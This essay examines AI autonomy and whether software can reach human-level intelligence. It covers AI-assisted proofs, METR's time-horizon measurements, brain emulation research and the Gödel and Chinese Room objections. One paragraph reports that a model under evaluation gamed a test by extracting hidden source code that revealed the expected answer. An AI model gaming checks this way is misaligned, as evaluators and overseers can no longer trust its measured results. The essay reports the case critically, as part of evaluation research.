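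A weakness of the scale is that it combines taking the initiative with working unaided. Suppose a system gets one request and then works alone for a week. It waits to be asked, like a consultant, but works unaided, like an agent.

### Two cases from mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof uses a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn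 one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. Using Lean made the checking largely automatic. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the top means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to confirm that.

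Claude therefore did much of the hardest technical work, while Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. If Claude had picked its own projects by their estimated chance of success, it might not have chosen the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to work within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

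Claude showed more initiative in an earlier case. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but found a related result. It then volunteered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, posted on 6 October 2026, involved much less steering. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post *New Math from OpenAI*, an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. For most of them, the model had to find an approach, pursue it and write up the result without a mathematician suggesting what to try next.

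The model did not choose the problems, though, and mathematicians had already stated them precisely. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, so people had to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so neither the model nor the company had caught it in time. A 9% success rate is excellent for open problems, but a researcher working alone also has to be able to tell which solutions are correct.

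Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well because a precise question and a mechanical check replace two of the six kinds of help. Most jobs have neither. But the help may not have been necessary, since Claude might have found the proof without Alpöge, given enough attempts. The way to find out is to withdraw the help and see what the system can still do.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR. It measures the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, where "length" means the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

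1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human eight hours or more.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses estimates.
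3. An AI agent attempts each task six times with no human help, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

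Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives one half), and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two results imply that b is about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on about two thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

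METR says that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

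A 50% success rate is also far too low for work that nobody checks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. The model overestimates GPT-5's 80% horizon, predicting 44 minutes when METR measured 25. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

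### The latest values and what they leave out

By early 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for many of them were guesses. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

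On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the one-week figure, and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

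Errors in those times strongly affect the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

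Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

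Cheating is a more serious problem for autonomy. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. An agent that passes a task's check without achieving the task's purpose still needs a supervisor, however long its tasks are.

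The tasks are also cleaner than real work. They require no knowledge of earlier conversations or familiarity with a code base, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

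The November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires framing a problem as well as solving it. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The rate of improvement is hard to estimate because there are only a few such tasks.

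Tests on real work also show a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons for real tasks. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam's corresponding estimates for METR-style tasks were 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates are reconstructed from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, which suggests that a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks is still far from being able to do a week of unsupervised office work.

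### What "software-defined" means

This report uses "software-defined", which is not a standard term in AI research, to describe a system that consists entirely of programs and data and runs on general-purpose computers. The system may use specialised chips, which change only its speed and cost, but a system that needed living neurons would not qualify.

Such a system can be copied, paused and moved. To do this with an agent built on a language model, an engineer would copy the weights, the surrounding program, the text accumulated so far and the files the agent was working on. A second machine could then continue from the same point, immediately or a year later. METR can therefore give an agent the same task six times without the agent remembering earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person.

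Each new surgeon takes years to train, but once a program has learned a skill, every copy of it has that skill too. More copies don't make the system capable of longer tasks, though. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each do one. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because each fix reveals problems that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

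Full autonomy, in the sense used here, means that a system needs no help with its work. Being software does not make the system independent of its owner, because whoever controls the computers can pause or delete it.

### Whether a body is necessary

Some definitions of AGI, such as Burnell and Kelly's, cover only cognition, while others, such as Gubrud's, include physical work. *Levels of AGI* holds that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for generality, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

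Requiring control of a body would not rule out software. Software already controls driverless cars, and an owner can install the same program in a whole fleet. However, a program driving in traffic has to find a safe place to stop before it can pause.

Driving is a good test because a person and a program can use the same car. If the person can get through a junction and the program can't, the program's perception or judgement is at fault. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, within limits such as a defined service area. When a car meets a confusing scene, it can request help from a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a path but does not steer. These cars need less moment-to-moment help than most language-model agents, yet nobody calls them AGI, because they can only drive. Claude has much broader abilities but needs more human guidance.

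Driving also shows how much a cognition-only definition can include. Most people learn to drive with some tens of hours of practice. They use vision and quick reactions, which Hendrycks and colleagues count among their ten abilities, and the ability to learn a new skill, which *Levels of AGI* includes. If a supposed AGI had cameras and controls but could not learn to drive with far more practice than people need, the failure would count against it even though it has no body of its own. A lack of driving experience would not count against it if nobody had ever connected it to a car.

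Robots are harder to judge, because a good program can fail if the robot's hand is clumsy. One way to tell whether the hardware or the software is at fault is to have a person operate the same robot by remote control. In 2024, researchers at Stanford showed that Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, could cook and clean when a person guided its arms, but could do far fewer chores on its own. The hardware was good enough for all of these chores, so the software was what kept the robot from doing more of them alone.

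Some researchers make a stronger claim, that intelligence can develop only through acting in the physical world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that AI should start from machines that sense and act, rather than from manipulating symbols. If the stronger claim is right, a program trained only on text will never be generally intelligent. But the claim is about how intelligence develops, so it is an objection to language models more than to software in general. A program could learn by controlling a robot, or perhaps a simulated one, and engineers could then copy what it had learned to a computer with no robot attached.

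A test of whether software can match human intelligence should require a system to perceive and act through whatever sensors and controls it has, but should not require human strength or dexterity. Wozniak's coffee test would then be fair only if the human also had to make the coffee by controlling the same robot.

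## The argument that software can do what a brain does

Human brains already choose, carry out and check their own work, and brains are physical objects. Many people who think AGI is possible therefore argue as follows:

1. A physical brain produces human intelligence.
2. A computer can simulate the relevant physical processes accurately enough.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation would produce the same intelligent behaviour.
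4. Therefore software can, in principle, have human-level intelligence.

This argument is about programs in general, not language models in particular. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

### Whether the brain produces intelligence

A stroke in one part of the brain can destroy the ability to understand speech, while damage elsewhere can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Anaesthetics stop thought altogether by acting on nerve cells. A dualist, who believes the mind is not physical, could reply that the brain is only a receiver, since breaking a radio also distorts the music. But a signal from a non-physical mind would have to make some nerve cells fire without a sufficient physical cause, and nobody has found any that do. Even Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical and call their own position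 a strict materialism.

Brains also depend on hormones, senses and years of upbringing, so a simulation might have to include parts of a body and a world to learn in. That would add a lot of work, but the argument would still apply, because bodies and surroundings are physical too.

### What a computer can simulate

The Church–Turing thesis covers only what a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. People sometimes cite it as proof that a computer can simulate a brain, but a brain is a physical system, and physical systems might behave in ways that no procedure can calculate.

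In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this, because they move between separate states while quantum systems can vary continuously. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could do it.

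| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One Turing machine can imitate all the others | Proved |
| A Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by a mechanical procedure (Church–Turing thesis) | Widely accepted, but too informal to prove |
| A computer can approximate a finite quantum system as closely as one likes, given its equations and starting state | Proved within standard quantum mechanics |
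| A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system (Deutsch's principle) | Conjecture about nature |

Ordinary computers can compute every function that quantum computers can, though quantum computers can be far faster. An exact description of n two-state particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles could need more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe. No ordinary computer will ever simulate a whole brain in that much detail. The premise is plausible only if a much coarser description is enough, perhaps one whose basic units are neurons and the synapses that connect them.

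Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, and the brain's temperature varies slightly, yet people keep thinking. Intelligence should therefore survive simulation errors of a similar size, provided they are random. Errors that all go in one direction are more dangerous, because a model that made every synapse slightly too strong could fall into something like a seizure. The simulation also doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do, since a simulated brain could make different choices from the original and be just as intelligent.

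The most radical objection is that brains use physics that no computer can simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it a widely accepted conjecture that physical processes are computable, but notes that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve incomputable physics. No experiment has found such a process. A milder possibility is that brains use large-scale quantum effects, which would make brains slow to simulate on ordinary computers. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects in neurons would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of quantum theories of mind dispute some of his assumptions, but they have not shown that thinking depends on these effects.

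### Why the material might not matter

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other mental states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away and avoid the same thing later. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus could be in pain despite having a very different nervous system from ours, so pain can't simply be one kind of human brain activity. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different materials can play the same role, just as either a spring and balance wheel or a quartz crystal can keep time in a watch.

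If functionalism is true of intelligence, a computer with the right organisation would be intelligent. The premise about behaviour requires a weaker assumption. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can still accept that a simulated brain would send the same signals to the muscles as a real one. A simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated storm produces no real rain, because the answers are information. The brain's signals to the muscles are also information, so a computer can produce them as well as a brain can.

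How a model gets its answers still matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A model that has only matched past behaviour may fail in new situations, so the premise is much more likely to hold for emulations.

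### Chalmers's two arguments

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this reasoning into a prediction. His argument from emulation is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He concluded that such an AI will exist before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. By "before long" he meant within centuries.

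Chalmers argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence through variation and selection alone, with no goal and no understanding of the result. He infers that people, who can plan ahead as well as use trial and error, should also be able to produce human-level AI before long.

A selection effect weakens this argument. Any species able to consider it will find that evolution produced their intelligence, even if such intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion. Crows and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, which suggests that at least the early steps were not flukes, but neither reached the human level. Evolution also worked in living tissue over hundreds of millions of years, so its success doesn't show that a program could do the same, or how much computation the search would take.

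Emulation would copy a design that already works, but it needs an accurate model of a brain, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can obtain. The argument from evolution does not depend on such a model, because evolution produced brains without one. Neither argument involves training on text, so a failure of language models would not weaken either, and neither gives a reason to think that language models will succeed.

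### Fruit flies in software

Brain emulation is now an experimental field, though researchers still work with very small brains. To map a brain, they preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses.

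The first connectome, finished in 1986, was of a roundworm with 302 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presented the first connectome of a whole adult fruit-fly brain. Correcting it took 33 person-years (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*), and a later version has 139,255 neurons (Lin et al., *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*). In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al.) added a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

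In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the first fly map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, the only number the team had to tune. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

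They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. Of 106 types of neuron, the model predicted that 11 would trigger the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Only 4 of the other 95 did. This is strong evidence that a description at the level of neurons and synapses can capture some of what a brain does.

Giving a model a body is harder. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version with about 140,000 neurons that controlled a virtual body with 87 joints. The fly walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. But a controller, trained to imitate real flies, moved its legs, and the team manually set how strongly a few brain signals affected the body.

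Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them. This fly walked too, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate. Eon had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the result was not a "full blown copy", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

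*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual fly controlled by a simulation of 172,433 cells from a real female fly's brain and nerve cord. Without any training, the virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. It reached only 18% when the researchers changed which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections. The model could also learn. After weakening one class of synapse to make the model's activity more realistic, the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal, and none of 20 virtual flies then went to that odour. All 20 still went to it when the signal had been given without the odour.

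Much of the navigation, however, came from a hand-written rule rather than the wiring. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the model and traced its success to this rule, which steered the fly by comparing the odour on its two sides. The network gave the rule one number, a measure of how strongly the network favoured approaching the odour. Without the rule, the fly reached 1.9 sources on average, no better than a random walk. When the number was fixed, the fly reached 23.5 with the original network and 22.9 with a shuffled one. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that their tests did not show that the connectome computed the turn.

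Muñoz Arias also ran two complete fly nervous systems, with 155,858 and 166,700 neurons, in virtual bodies. The wiring alone extended the proboscis towards sugar and made the legs resist a push. The legs still resisted after 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles, including replacing them with electric motors. This is a small example of multiple realisability. But the flies could not walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without extra controllers.

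The coordination may be missing because the data are incomplete. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each one is. It also leaves out most direct electrical connections and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted model, 68% of the cells that encode odours for learning fired in response to any odour, compared with 5–10% in real flies. Most of this error came from treating one class of synapse as too strong. These failures don't show that a fly's brain does anything a computer can't simulate, but the models are still far from complete emulations.

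### How much computation a brain does

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match the human brain. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

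After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. The range in this older estimate is wide because it is unclear how much of the detail inside a neuron matters. The estimate assumes that the right software already exists.

Present hardware covers most of this range. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI, which is more than Carlsmith's central figure. A cluster of 100,000 such chips has a peak of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 2,500 times the top of the synapse-based range but a quarter of 10²¹.

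Emulation also needs memory and fast connections between chips. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15–30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1–2 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough to emulate a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same rate per neuron, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3–2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. The true figure is probably higher if human neurons have more synapses or if the details inside each cell matter.

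### AIXI, the best possible agent

Mathematicians have also studied ideal intelligence without reference to brains. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an imaginary agent that makes the best possible use of its experience. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. Each starts with the same weight as in Legg and Hutter's formula, 2^(−K), so environments with shorter programs count for more.
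2. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation.
3. It works out the future reward that each plan would earn under every hypothesis, and averages these rewards using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and repeats the process.

A hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Suppose the shorter one gives each of 20 binary observations a probability of 1/2, while the longer one correctly predicts all of them with certainty. The shorter one's weight then falls by a factor of 2²⁰ relative to the longer one's, which leaves the longer one with 1,024 times as much weight. AIXI therefore gives simpler explanations more weight at the start, but strong enough evidence shifts the weight to a more complex one.

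AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. But that score is a weighted average across environments, so a specialist can still beat AIXI in a particular environment, as Genewein and colleagues explain.

No computer can run AIXI. It would have to compute the output of every possible program, but some programs run forever without producing an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter devised a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a time limit t, but it needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for every action. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. Other researchers built much cruder approximations that learned simple games, including a reduced version of Pac-Man.

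AIXI therefore shows less than a working construction would. It sets an upper limit on one measure of intelligence, but that doesn't show that any program can get as close to the limit as a human does. Hutter's restricted version will do at least as well as any program within its limits whose performance it can verify, so it could match a human only if a suitable human-level program exists. The argument from the brain is meant to show that one does.

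### Cost, method and date

Even if every premise is true, emulating a human brain could be too expensive. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm study to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

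Besides a map, researchers would need to know how the neurons behave. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to remain limited. They propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn rules for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then applying those rules to mammals.

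These obstacles matter only for emulation. An intelligent program need not copy a brain, just as an aeroplane need not flap its wings, and a different design could avoid scanning. But the argument doesn't identify such a design or a way to find one. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware already exists and the right program is missing. The premises give no way to estimate how long it will take to find.

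## Objections from logic and from understanding

Several philosophers have argued that no program can think as people do. J.R. Lucas argued from mathematical logic that minds can do something machines can't. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that explicit rules can't reproduce human skill. Some of these philosophers denied that software could match human performance, while others accepted that it could and denied only that it would understand anything.

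### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program could check any proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system F that includes simple arithmetic, one can write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Suppose F did prove G. F could then prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic. But G is the claim that no such proof exists, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, therefore, it can't prove G, and so G is true. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent F can't prove the standard formula for its own consistency.

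Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue against the possibility of a mechanical mind:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so some formal system describes everything it can assert about arithmetic.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine can't assert the system's Gödel sentence.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
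4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas allows that a machine could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour but denies that one machine could simulate every piece, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number.

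The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning proves only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but a system that matched a human mathematician might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether it was consistent.

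Lucas answers that we can reasonably assert our own consistency. He regards people's contradictions as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, because we withdraw them when we notice them. A truly inconsistent system would assert anything. This is a fair description of careful people, but a policy of correcting contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which seemed obviously sound, turned out to be inconsistent. A machine could also adopt the same policy.

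Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, produces a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018, therefore, nobody knew whether the system was consistent. The proof of November 2026, much of which was done by a machine, settled the question.

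Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first but didn't think he had proved it. Koellner examines the question in a formal theory of arithmetic, truth and what an idealised human could prove. In this theory, it is consistent to suppose that the idealised human's mind is a machine, and even that the human knows this. A contradiction arises only if the human is also supposed to know *which* machine it is.

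### Penrose's revised argument

Penrose, who revived Lucas's argument in 1989, published a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is consistent. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F must then be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures my reasoning.
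3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence, yet I have just reached it from the same supposition.
5. So F doesn't capture my reasoning after all, and the same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument at first, but came to think that the flaw was the assumption that we can know our own reasoning is sound. Our reasoning may be sound, but being unshakeably certain that it is leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines. An example is a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would know that I believed it, so my beliefs would be contradictory. If I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can conclude that I don't believe S. But that is what S states, so I now believe S. This reasoning assumes nothing about computation, so the contradiction that Penrose derives is no evidence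 that the mind isn't a computer.

Penrose (1996) replied that a reasoner can trust itself if it only makes claims that a particular computation will never stop. The sentence S is not such a claim, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Logicians have since tried to make the revised argument precise, with little success. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on truth either break the reasoning or bring in further presuppositions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument is invalid in a natural formal system for stating it. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a pathological feature of the theory.

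### What Gödel's reasoning does rule out

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses Gödel's method to prove a narrower theorem about an AI that either answers a question or abstains. The AI counts as accurate if its answers are never wrong, and as trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A program can be written to ask the AI whether that same program will eventually stop, then run forever if the AI answers yes and stop at once otherwise. An accurate AI can't answer yes, so the program will stop. Anyone who trusts the AI can prove this, but the AI can never give the right answer.

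Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, but their definition of "human-level" requires an AI to solve every problem for which any human has a provably correct solution. People have similar limits. In 1962 the philosopher C.H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, but nobody concludes that Lucas lacked human-level intelligence. Real AI systems also make mistakes, so they aren't accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense. Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

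Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, goes further and argues that machines can verify their own consistency. Peano arithmetic can't prove the single formula stating that none of its proofs ends in 0 = 1. But Artemov gives a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and constructs a second one, also in Peano arithmetic, showing that the first does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always works. Artemov considers this a proof of consistency in the original sense of the word. Whether it is one is a matter of interpretation, since a trivial procedure passes the same formal test, and he excludes it by an informal judgement about what counts as a genuine proof. The reply to Lucas doesn't depend on whether Artemov is right, because Lucas still has to show that people can recognise the consistency of a system as capable as themselves.

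If Lucas were right, software would fall short of human performance, but only on a kind of question that he admits is "niggling". His argument would not rule out software that meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, DeepMind's "competent" level or Legg's minimal AGI. It might not even rule out Legg's full AGI, which covers what human minds have been shown to do, because nobody has identified a formal system that matches human mathematical ability and then recognised its Gödel sentence as true. Penrose's idea that consciousness involves incomputable physics has much broader consequences. It would rule out both real understanding and full human-level performance in software, and it would undermine the argument from the brain. However, the logical arguments give little reason to believe his idea.

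### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to the view, held by some researchers, that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though that isn't stated in the story.

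Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside send in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to send back, going by their shapes alone. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He argues as follows:

1. The man in the room runs the program and gives the right answers.
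2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

In Searle's terms, the program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, or meaning.

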